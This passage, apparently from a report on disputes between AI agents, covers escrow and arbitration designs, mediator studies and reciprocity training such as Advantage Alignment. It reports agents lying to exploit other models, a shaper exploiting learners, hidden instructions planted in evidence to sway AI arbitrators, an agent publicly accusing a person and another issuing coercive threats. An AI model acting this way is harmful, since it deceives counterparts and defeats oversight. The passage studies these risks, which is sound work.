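| Tell the counterpart what happened and ask for a remedy | Accuse the counterpart in public |
| Alert its principal or the platform's operator | File a formal claim, post a bond or agree compensation |

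The steps on the left do little harm if the grievance turns out to be false, and the agent can reverse most of them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies a similar test to failed jobs. Software can hand the job to another agent if the effects are reversible, but the work must stop or go to a person if they are irreversible and the stakes are high. The attack on Shambaugh showed that a public accusation belongs with the irreversible steps.

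Waiting for approval can make an agent miss a deadline. The billing agent in the earlier example needs its function back by 18:00, and its developer may be in meetings all afternoon. For jobs worth up to $1,000, Stone gives the principal 72 hours to act on an agent's flag, after which the flag can no longer support a claim. A principal who is away for a long weekend could lose a good claim. The agent should therefore raise the flag early, state the deadline in the first line and know whom to contact if nobody answers.

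Asking a person about everything doesn't work either. If a company's agents complete 10,000 transactions a day and flag one in 200, reviewing the 50 flags at ten minutes each would take one person more than eight hours. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking. The researchers would let low-stakes work proceed and ask for a person's attention when the stakes or uncertainty is high.

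Principals can also give limited approval in advance, for example by letting an agent accept any refund that covers at least 90% of a loss under $50. Or they can let someone else approve a step. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard in which an assistant agent cannot release its user's money alone. Either the user or an underwriter, a firm that has agreed to cover certain losses, must also sign. The underwriter can answer when the user is asleep, and it has a reason to be careful because it would pay for a covered mistake.

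Whom an agent can turn to in a dispute depends on who governs both sides. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can decide the dispute itself. If several organisations share a platform and a set of rules, none of them can control the others' agents, so they need a procedure they have all accepted. On the open internet there may be no common authority. An agent there should agree with its counterpart on how to handle disputes before it starts work, because a counterpart that has already been paid has little reason to accept an arbiter.

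### What a mediator can add

A mediator is most useful when a deal would suit both sides but they have not found it. Hale and Gratch tested AI mediators in a study published in September 2026. In every dispute, a person played the seller in the basketball-jersey quarrel described earlier and GPT-4o played the buyer, so the study covers disputes between a person and an AI, not between two agents.

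Of the 164 sellers, 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had a human mediator recruited online, and 59 had none. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini rated the need to step in from one to ten after each message, and GPT-5 wrote a response if the rating was above seven. The mediators could see how each seller had divided 100 points among the issues by importance, as well as the buyer's fixed priorities.

| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
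|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes ending without a deal | 47% | 54% | 58% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the AI mediator could have reduced failures by as much as 25 percentage points compared with no mediator, or increased them by as much as 11.

The AI mediator seemed to calm people. On a scale from 0 to 1, sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 before its messages to 0.18 after them, but did not fall significantly with a human mediator or with no mediator. GPT-4.1 rated these emotions from the text. Its ratings of anger agreed moderately with people's, but its ratings of fear and sadness, which were also part of the score, hardly agreed with people's at all.

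The AI mediator also proposed trades, which may matter more between two agents than a calmer tone. It suggested one at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators, who tended to make vague appeals for compromise. When the two sides cared about different things, sellers got better deals with an AI mediator than with a human one. The two sides' combined points were also higher, but that difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

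Both sides could score well by trading concessions. The buyer valued a refund at 57 points. Sellers on average valued avoiding one at 39 and getting the buyer's bad review removed at 30. If the seller gives a full refund, the buyer removes the review, the seller's own review stays up and both apologise, the buyer gets 70 points and the average seller about 61. Walking out gave each side nothing, yet more than half of the disputes ended that way. In one, both sides had accepted a return for a full refund but were still arguing over an apology when the talks collapsed.

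A mediator between coding agents could find such trades if it knew both sets of instructions, like the single agent in the study by Mediratta and colleagues. But an agent may need permission to reveal its instructions even to a mediator, and any deal that gives up part of the task still needs the principal's approval. The human mediators in Hale and Gratch's study were novices, so the results do not show how an AI would compare with a professional mediator.

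### A challenge procedure, step by step

If mediation fails, somebody has to impose an outcome, which is easier if a neutral party already holds the money. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a procedure for this. Suppose a client agent hires a worker agent to translate a manual for $100.

1. The client pays the $100 into escrow, and the worker adds a stake of, say, $25. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that moves money when certain conditions are met, holds both sums. It also contains an arbitration clause.
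2. The worker delivers the translation. The contract treats the job as successful unless the client challenges it within an agreed period.
3. To challenge, the client posts a bond that matches the worker's stake, here $25.
4. Software tries to settle the matter, for example by running tests that both sides accepted beforehand.
5. If it cannot, the dispute goes to a panel of human experts or AI agents.
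6. The panel's ruling triggers the contract, which releases the money or makes the losing side forfeit it.
7. If an error comes to light later, even after the challenge period, the worker's reputation score changes although no money does.

Most jobs would finish at the second step without anybody judging them, which keeps the procedure cheap. The disadvantage is that silence counts as acceptance. A client that lacks the time or skill to check the translation pays for it anyway, and a worker that plants a fault only has to keep it hidden until the period ends. The period should be long enough for a person to reply, since the bond is the principal's money.

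If the worker passed part of the job to a third agent, the client claims against the worker, and the worker claims against its subcontractor. In a long chain, the person at the start may not know who did what. Tomašev and colleagues suggest fixed points where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority.

In the working paper *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) takes the opposite approach to timing by having a separate branch of the system check each result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible action. A good enough checker would catch the planted fault earlier. But checking slows every job to prevent a few disputes, so it makes more sense for deleting a database than for translating a manual.

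### How large a bond should be

A bond discourages a client from challenging good work in the hope of getting it for nothing. A bond that is too large also discourages honest complaints.

Suppose a claimant recovers *V* if it wins and loses its bond *B* if it does not. If its chance of winning is *p*, its expected gain is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*B*. This is positive when

*p* > *B*/(*V* + *B*)

If a job is worth $100 and a challenge requires a $25 bond, the challenge is worthwhile when the claimant's chance of winning is above 20%. A $100 bond raises this threshold to 50%. The claimant also has to cover the cost of gathering evidence, even after winning. For a job worth *V*, a bond of *B* and an evidence cost of *c*, the threshold is (*B* + *c*)/(*V* + *B*). With a $25 bond, spending $10 on evidence raises the threshold from 20% to 28%.

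The worker's stake is meant to deter cheating. Suppose an honest translation costs the worker $60 in computing time and a useless one costs nothing. Cheating saves $60, but a worker that is caught loses the $100 payment and its stake *S*. Cheating earns less on average than honest work if the chance of being caught is above 60/(100 + *S*). The table shows what happens when the bond and the stake are equal.

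| Bond and stake | Client challenges if its chance of winning is above | Cheating does not pay if the chance of being caught is above |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 20% | 48% |
| $50 | 33% | 40% |
| $100 | 50% | 30% |

If the worker's stake and the client's bond must be equal, raising them makes cheating more expensive but also makes clients less willing to challenge it, so fewer cheats get caught. A designer could avoid this problem by asking for a large stake from the worker and a small bond from the client. A small bond also helps clients with little money, who might be unable to post a large one even if their case is strong.

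To apply the threshold, a claimant needs to estimate its chance of winning, including the chance that the panel makes a mistake. Under Stone's draft, a losing claimant forfeits a filing fee of 10% of the job's value and pays the arbitrators another 2%, so losing a baseless claim over a $100 job costs $12. If the panel wrongly upholds one such claim in eight, a claimant that knows it has no case still gains $2 on average (1/8 × $100 − 7/8 × $12). Stone would also limit each principal's filings to 0.5% of its recent transactions, which reduces this abuse without making honest claims more expensive.

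Fees can make small jobs not worth disputing. Stone's minimum fee is $1, so a client with a claim over a ten-cent job would need at least a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, even before paying the arbitrators. Agents may make thousands of such purchases a day, and they would usually do better to combine similar claims or stop buying from the seller than to dispute each purchase.

### What tamper-evident records can settle

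Several proposals base rulings on records that nobody can change unnoticed. They differ in what the record covers and how much they leave to judgment. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on fixed rules. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) would have the smart contract serve as the agreement, the escrow and the court.

| Proposal | Evidence | Who decides | Possible outcomes |
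|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Mathematical proof that a computation is complete | The contract's code | Payment or no payment |
| Hu and colleagues | Signed records of prompts, replies and tool use | Rules that a regulator's software applies | Loss of a stake or of permissions |
| Stone | Linked record of an agent's actions, plus agreed tests | Code for clear breaches, a panel for the rest | Release, refund or split of the payment |
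| Hua and colleagues | Signed agreement and proof of delivery, such as a bank receipt | An evaluator or arbiter | Refund of the fee, loss of collateral, compensation from the underwriter |

Hu and colleagues built a prototype in which each agent signs its records and the system collects them in batches of 128. The system computes a short code from each batch and stores it on a ledger that the authorised organisations share. If anybody later alters a record, the code no longer matches. Storing a code took less than a third of a second in at least 99% of requests, but that excludes the time needed to fill a batch, so a record could wait much longer for this protection when agents produce few records. The prototype's other test measured how well it detected attacks, not whether it decided disputes correctly.

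Even a complete and truthful record may not answer the main question in a dispute. Stone cites data from Kleros, an online arbitration service, in which about 40% of cases were about what the agreement meant, not what anyone had done. In an example from the draft, a business sends an agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland without naming the state. The agent books one in Maine, but the business wanted Oregon. The record of the agent's actions is perfect but doesn't resolve the dispute. An AI panel gives the business $175 back and leaves the seller $75 because the instruction was ambiguous.

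Code could have settled that case if the order had included a test for the state. Agents should agree on such tests before work starts, though they will rarely think of every test they need. Xu's approach suits jobs where a program can check everything that matters, so it doesn't suit most hotel bookings.

The designs also differ in what the victim can recover. Hua and colleagues separate the fee for a service from money the user hands over for the agent to use in the job. In their example, a user pays $2 to have $10 changed into Canadian dollars. If the $10 disappears, refunding the fee still leaves the user $10 short. The user can pay an extra 20 cents for an underwriter's protection, and the service provider puts up $1 as collateral. For larger sums, this kind of insurance may matter more than the quality of the arbitration, because even a correct ruling can't recover money from an agent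 that has none.

### What people can use now

Most of these designs exist only on paper or as prototypes. Stone's is an independent draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and it has not been approved as a standard. The draft also contradicts itself about what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. A table lists a refund for the buyer, but in the text Stone recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing another panel. Keeping the money in escrow is safer, because a refund would reward a buyer for overwhelming the panel with work. Kotecha (2025) submitted an earlier draft with similar aims, *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, which was due to expire in April 2026.

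Arbitration by AI is already available. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* cover two-party disputes on the association's online platform and give roles to both an AI arbitrator and a human one. The rules are not specific to agents, but two companies whose agents were in a dispute could presumably agree to use them.

The association is also working on agreements between agents. With the software company Integra Ledger, it has launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that adds a legal layer to existing payment systems. That layer covers what the parties agreed and how they will resolve disputes, according to The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol*. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists four things to establish: who is behind an action, whom they are acting for, what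 the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had. An agent could record all four before starting a job, whichever protocol it uses.

Some marketplaces have their own procedures. In February, Abba Baba (2026), which runs a marketplace where agents hire each other, described how it resolves disputes between agents that have never met. This is a company's account of its own product, so it is not evidence that the rulings are fair.

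The ordinary process for disputing payments is another route, but it may handle agents badly. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports a warning from a company that manages disputed card payments that fraud checks designed around human behaviour will wrongly flag more purchases as agents do more of the buying. The company advises businesses to record an agent's authority when they grant it, instead of reconstructing it after a dispute.

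The law is also unsettled. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), the arbitration association's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman argue that the legal system is unprepared for agents that make contracts at machine speed. McCormack's organisation sells arbitration, so it would benefit if companies acted on this argument. Still, naming an arbiter in the contract takes little effort, and it keeps two companies from arguing later about where to settle a dispute.

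### How arbitration can go wrong

A panel protects against individual mistakes only if its members make different ones. Suppose five arbitrators each decide wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases. If all five are copies of one model and always make the same mistake, the panel is wrong in 10% of cases, and its unanimous verdict looks more convincing than it should. If the disputants also run on that model, the panel could repeat the misreading that started the dispute. Stone recommends choosing arbitrators that use models from different providers.

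A party to a dispute can also manipulate an AI arbitrator through the evidence. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a dishonest worker could hide instructions to the AI checker in the work it submits. A file in evidence might likewise contain a hidden instruction to find in the worker's favour. This trick doesn't work on people, which is one reason to have a person on the panel when the stakes are high.

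Arbitrators may also collude. Stone's system requires four votes out of five to overturn the original record, and it draws the panel at random so that neither side can choose it. Suppose five arbitrators in a pool of 20 are colluding. The chance that at least four of them land on the same panel is only about 0.5%. But two are enough to prevent the other three from reaching four votes, and the chance of drawing at least two is about 37%. The high threshold therefore protects much better against corrupt decisions to overturn the record than against corrupt decisions to uphold it. The random draw doesn't help if the pool itself is biased, and in the system's first version one company, SwarmSync, would choose everyone in the pool.

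After the challenge period, Tomašev and colleagues' procedure relies on reputation alone, which does little against agents that can easily change their identities. Xu's design is especially vulnerable because it would let agents issue their own identities and borrow against their reputation. The certified identities in Hu and colleagues' design are harder to replace if the issuing authority checks who is behind each agent. A platform without such checks can hold part of every new agent's payment for longer, so that the agent still has money to lose when a hidden fault appears.

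Reputation records can also be wrong about agents that stay. An agent can build up a good score by accepting only easy jobs, and a client can damage a competitor by reporting failures that never happened. Tomašev and colleagues propose separate credentials for different kinds of work to deal with agents that take only easy jobs. But they also want the system to cancel an agent's permissions automatically if its score drops suddenly, so a burst of false complaints could shut down a competitor before anyone had examined any of them. Complaints should affect an agent's score only after a ruling, and a platform that needs to act sooner can limit the size of the agent's jobs until then.

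### When nobody takes responsibility

All these procedures begin with somebody noticing a problem and raising it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in teams often do neither. The study compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The agents in a team cooperated and had no dispute with one another.

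In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

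Capability does not explain this pattern in general. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on its own part, and teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, notice that it was missing sick patients, or try to fix the problem when they did notice. The next table gives the average results for all five models. The first column shows the increase over an ordinary team in the percentage of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, for each arrangement. The second shows how much of that gain remains after accounting for those three behaviours.

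| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and was allowed to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, set out what the system had to do to be safe. It did not make the agents test more, but it seems to have made them more cautious. Using the safety lead and the document together was the most reliable arrangement in both tasks, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the second. The gain from the group chat could have been due to chance, and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

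Requiring programmers to report any safety concern to the manager also failed to close the sepsis gap. A likely reason is that the rule applies only once somebody has a concern, and agents that never run the whole program seldom have one. Telling agents to refer every dispute to a person may have the same problem.

The study covers only Claude models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested the program or ignored a problem. Agents in a dispute may also behave differently from cooperative ones, since they have good reason to notice damage to their own work and perhaps even less reason to notice it in anyone else's. While the billing agent and the search agent argue about format_invoice, both may fail to check whether export.py still works for the customers who use it.

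Their developers could prevent this by putting one person or agent in charge of the shared file before any dispute arises, with permission to edit it and a duty to both developers. That person or agent can test the whole program and restore format_invoice in time for the 18:00 invoices, even if nobody has worked out who was at fault.

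## Training agents to respond in proportion

Putting someone in charge of a shared file can stop a dispute from spreading, but developers can also try to train agents to handle grievances better. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward is hard to choose because one obvious option produces an agent that cheats everyone, and another produces an agent that anyone can exploit.

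### Two rewards that fail

Suppose two untrained agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, and each cooperates half the time whatever the other has done. An agent averages 1.5 points when it cooperates and 3 when it defects, so training each agent on its own points makes both defect more. Once each cooperates only one time in ten, cooperating earns 0.3 points and defecting 1.4, so both keep moving towards constant defection. Cooperating would earn more if the counterpart rewarded it in later rounds, but neither agent has learned to reward it.

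In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that language models also fall into this trap, even though they learn human norms before this training begins. They trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own rewards, with each model playing against itself. In a prisoner's dilemma that called the moves A and B, the models cooperated some of the time at first and then drifted into defection.

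The researchers also designed a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each agent privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Both send a message and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims.

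The best joint strategy is for both agents to reveal their hands honestly and give all the coins to whichever agent values them more. Each agent then gets 100 points in about half the rounds and none in the rest, for an average of 50. Agents trained on their own rewards revealed their hands honestly, but then each claimed all ten coins. Each got five coins, worth either 50 points or 5, for an average of 27.5.

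Rewarding each agent for the sum of both agents' points fixes this, but it also rewards an agent for cooperating with a counterpart that always exploits it. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's choice to cooperate rather than defect raises the pair's total for the round from 5 points to 6 if B cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if B defects. Punishing B could still raise later totals by changing B's behaviour, but an agent that trains only with other cooperators has little opportunity to learn this.

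In Trust-and-Split, agents trained on the sum of both agents' points averaged 49.9 points with each other. When Piche and colleagues paired these cooperative agents with the greedy agents, the cooperative agents averaged 17.5 points and the greedy agents 50.6. The greedy agents earned hardly more than they could have by cooperating, while the cooperative agents earned almost two-thirds less than they had with each other.

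### Taking the counterpart's learning into account

Opponent shaping trains an agent on its own reward while accounting for how its behaviour changes what the counterpart learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach with a method called LOLA.

Let *V*(*θ*₁, *θ*₂) be agent 1's expected total reward when *θ*₁ describes its own strategy and *θ*₂ its counterpart's. Ordinary training changes *θ*₁ to increase *V*(*θ*₁, *θ*₂). LOLA changes *θ*₁ to increase *V*(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where Δ*θ*₂ is the change the counterpart is about to make as it learns from its own rewards. Agent 1 can influence that change, for example by answering defection with defection, so that the counterpart learns that defecting lowers its reward.

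Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each player −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, while pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98.

LOLA also worked in a harder game, in which two small neural networks moved around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Each agent had its own colour and lost two points whenever the other took a coin of that colour. Ordinary learners took any coin they could reach, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. But LOLA uses the counterpart's internal settings, which an agent would rarely know. When the agents had to estimate these settings from the counterpart's behaviour, the share of coins in their own colour fell to about 60%. The computation also grows with the square of the number of settings, which rules LOLA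 out for language models with billions of them.

### The Advantage Alignment update

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived a method that needs much less computation. They assume that the counterpart tries to increase its own reward and is more likely to choose moves with higher expected reward. They also prove that LOLA relies on a similar calculation but reaches it less directly.

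The method uses advantages. An agent's advantage in a round is how much better it does after the moves made there than it would be expected to do on average. If *A* stands for the agent's own advantage and *B* for its counterpart's, training gives the agent's move in round *t* this weight:

*A*ₜ + *βγB*ₜ(*γA*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*²*A*ₜ₋₂ + *γ*³*A*ₜ₋₃ + ...)

A positive weight makes the agent more likely to choose that move in similar situations, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Using *A*ₜ alone as the weight gives ordinary self-interested training. The rest of the formula multiplies the counterpart's current advantage, *B*ₜ, by the agent's past advantages (in brackets). The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes older rounds count for less. The number *β* sets the strength of this added term, and setting it to zero removes the term.

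Suppose that *β* is 1 and *γ* is 0.9, and that the agent makes a move that is slightly good for itself (*A*ₜ = 0.5) and good for its counterpart (*B*ₜ = 1). If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was −2, the weight is

0.5 + 1 × 0.9 × 1 × (0.9 × −2) = 0.5 − 1.62 = −1.12

If its earlier advantage was +2, the weight is 0.5 + 1.62 = 2.12. Self-interested training would give the move a weight of 0.5 in both cases. The next table also includes the weights for a move that harms the counterpart.

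| Agent's advantage in the previous round | Move that helps the counterpart (*B*ₜ = 1) | Move that harms the counterpart (*B*ₜ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.12 | 2.12 |
| +2 | 2.12 | −1.12 |

The agent learns to help a counterpart when their dealings have gone well for the agent, and to stop helping or do harm when they have gone badly. This gives a counterpart that wants points a reason to keep the dealings going well for the agent.

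The formula also allows proportionate responses and forgiveness. If the agent's earlier advantage was only −0.5, the weight of the helpful move is about +0.10, so training still favours helping after a small loss. If the agent's advantage was −2 two rounds ago and +2 in the last round, the weight is 0.66, and training favours helping again.

However, a past advantage does not record who caused a loss. An agent that did badly through its own mistake gets the same negative number as one whose counterpart cheated, so it could learn to punish an innocent partner. ReTAS attempted to train against biased blame, a part of the problem that this update leaves out.

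The starting point may matter too. Duque and colleagues prove that their addition has no effect on strategies that are already best replies to each other. Always defecting is a best reply to an agent that always defects, so the addition alone should not get two such agents to cooperate. A model that still cooperates some of the time is a better place to start training.

### Advantage Alignment in language models

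Piche and colleagues adapted the method to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. To estimate advantages, they ran groups of games with the same random events, such as the same hands of rock, paper and scissors. They compared an agent's points from a given round onwards with its average in the other games in the group, so that lucky hands would not be mistaken for good decisions. In half of the training games, the agent played against an earlier version of itself.

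Training used both agents' rewards, which a developer can supply when it controls both, but the trained agent sees only what an ordinary player would see.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with agents that always cooperate, and lost little to agents that always defect after the first round. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split and in Split No-Comm, where two agents divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. "Greedy" agents try to take everything, and "cooperators" always leave items to whoever values them more.

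| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator against greedy agent | 68.3 against 141.7 | 17.5 against 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent against greedy agent | 82.0 against 86.5 | 26.2 against 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent against cooperator | 134.0 against 102.7 | 44.9 against 37.1 |

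The trained agents did much better with each other than greedy agents did, and they lost very little against a greedy one. In one published game of Trust-and-Split, a trained agent claimed the coins after its counterpart was greedy, then resumed cooperating two rounds later, once its counterpart had. In a game of Split No-Comm, another agent punished a single defection for two rounds before relenting.

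The last row is less encouraging, because the trained agents took advantage of cooperators that never punished them. Failed training runs may explain part of this. In both games, the averages cover eight runs, two of which ended with greedy agents. If those agents did as well against cooperators as the greedy agents in the table, the other six runs in Trust-and-Split would average about 43.0 points, compared with the cooperators' 43.6, which is no exploitation. In Split No-Comm, the other six would still average about 131 points to the cooperators' 114, so some exploitation would remain.

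An agent that exploits only partners who never object is hard for a developer to catch, because nobody complains. It may also exploit agents that have learned to be patient, because a lenient partner can look like one that will put up with anything.

### Agents that learn to exploit

Testing an agent against a fixed set of opponents can miss a weakness that a determined opponent would find. Piche and colleagues therefore froze one agent and trained another to earn as much as possible against it in Trust-and-Split.

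They first froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small Qwen agent began to exploit it. The Qwen agent sometimes said that scissors beat rock, to make it seem to value the coins more, and asked the larger model to claim fewer, which it did. In the published example, GPT-OSS-120B worked through the arithmetic without considering whether the other agent was lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial OpenAI model, had a similar result after about 150 steps.

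When the frozen opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate. This result, averaged over eight runs, is the best evidence that the training produces a useful kind of firmness. But the learners all used the same training method, and a better search might still find a weakness. The large model might also have been harder to fool with more reasoning.

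### What the method depends on

Piche and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and did three runs of each version. These are the average points the resulting agents scored when they played each other.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No games against earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
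| No grouping of games with the same random events | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term (*β* = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, every run became greedy. Playing against earlier versions of the agent mattered only in Split No-Comm, and grouping the games mattered only in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free-form messages make results vary more. A developer who tried the method in only one game could easily drop a part that matters in another.

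If *β*, the strength of the term, is too small, agents become greedy. If it is too large, they can increase the weight of their moves by making their own advantages negative. The formula multiplies an agent's past advantage by its counterpart's present one, so two negative values give a positive product, and a rule meant to teach reciprocity could therefore reward feuding.

In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the eight runs was unstable. In the failed runs, the probabilities a model assigned to its own words while playing stopped matching those the training software calculated. The updates then went wrong, the model's language deteriorated, and it stopped following the required format. The method also failed in all three runs with Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, whose output became malformed after about 400 training steps. The researchers reused the settings they chose for Qwen, so different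 settings might have worked.

The games leave out much of what makes real disputes dangerous. The worst an agent can do in them is defect or claim everything. It cannot delete a counterpart's files, so it has no chance to learn not to. The games also have no outside errors that change a move after an agent has chosen it, and no third party whom a deal between the two agents could hurt.

### Shaping that serves exploitation

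Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used the same general idea to produce a very different agent. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains one agent, the shaper, against an ordinary learner. The two play five episodes of 20 rounds, and the ordinary learner updates after each episode. The shaper sees a running count of past outcomes and updates only after all five episodes, so it learns which behaviour scores best across several of the other learner's updates.

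In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 point each. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner 0.10. The shaper cooperated enough at first to keep the learner cooperating, then gradually stopped. The learner had learned to keep cooperating with an agent that almost never cooperated back, and would have earned ten times as much by always defecting.

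The method worked just as well for teaching cooperation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, its counterpart learned to cooperate and averaged 2.86 points, although the counterpart's own payoffs had not changed. When they rewarded the shaper for the sum of both players' points, the shaper cooperated while its counterpart defected. Summed rewards produced the same weakness in Trust-and-Split.

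These experiments all used one very small model, with 2 billion parameters, that answered with a single word. The results are still a reason to be careful with agents that keep learning from their dealings with others. A counterpart could teach such an agent to accept bad treatment one update at a time, without any single round looking like an attack. A developer can reduce this risk by freezing the agent's weights while it works and reviewing its experience before training on it.

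### Cooperation from a variety of partners

Special updates may not always be necessary. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on their own rewards in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had.

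These agents learned to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple programs, or told the agents whom they were playing, the agents defected.

An agent that meets many unknown partners has to work out each one's strategy during the game and adapt to it. This makes it vulnerable to extortion, because a partner can steer it into cooperating on unfair terms. When the researchers trained two extortionate agents against each other, each steered the other towards more cooperation, and training reinforced that cooperation.

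Playing earlier versions of themselves did not have this effect on the Qwen agents trained without the Advantage Alignment term. Those partners may have been too similar, or the method may not carry over from small networks to language models. If it does carry over, one practical advantage is that the agents never need to see one another's rewards. Developers could also easily add variety by including fixed programs and models from other companies.

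### Prompts for restraint

None of this training deals with the wording of a complaint or the use of dangerous tools. The simplest way to influence either is an instruction in the agent's prompt. In the tests with Atlas, the uncooperative AI worker, an instruction not to coerce was enough to stop existential threats. The personality file in the matplotlib case shows that a prompt can also make an agent less restrained.

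*Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) tested a prompt based on nonviolent communication, a method in which people describe what happened and what they need without judging one another. Models talked to simulated users with low, medium or high resistance, and another model rated how each conversation developed. The prompt made de-escalation more common with all three kinds of user and reduced escalation with the most resistant users. But the simulated users were not agents with conflicting assignments, so the result mainly supports using the prompt to improve wording.

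*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) studied models' actions in a wargame where they played nations. One version added a prompt to reflect on de-escalation. Another lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, from 1.0 to 0.01. Each change reduced violent escalation by more than 80% and posturing by more than 40%. With the reflection prompt, the models took no nuclear actions, compared with an average of 0.08 per nation in each unmodified simulation.

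The effect of temperature suggests that many of the violent actions were not the model's most likely option. At a temperature of 0.01, a model nearly always picks its most likely option, but at 1.0 it sometimes picks an unlikely one. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a day at 1.0 will pick many unlikely options, so a developer could use a low temperature for decisions that involve destructive tools.

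Prompts work less well when the agent has to judge what counts as a wrong. Piche and colleagues told an untrained Qwen model to play tit-for-tat and explained how. The model did so in the prisoner's dilemma, where it only had to copy the letter for its counterpart's last move, but it did not cooperate reliably in the other two games, where it had to decide whether the counterpart had claimed too much or lied about its hand.

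### Preference data

Developers can also train a model on preferences. People or another model compare alternative replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. For disputes, a developer could use pairs like the two messages about format_invoice and mark the measured one as better.

The evidence that this produces restraint is indirect. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which put models through simulated nuclear crises, suggests that preference training explains why GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games. A model rewarded for diplomatic language may come to treat de-escalation as good in itself. The authors acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, since the training details are not public.

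The restraint was unreliable, whatever its cause. GPT-5.2 acted against its own strategic interests in open-ended games and won none of them, but it became much more aggressive in games with a deadline and won 75% of those. Twice a crisis reached the highest level of nuclear war, although GPT-5.2 had not chosen that level. Agents at work often have deadlines, as the billing agent did, so training examples without time pressure could teach them a restraint that disappears under a deadline.

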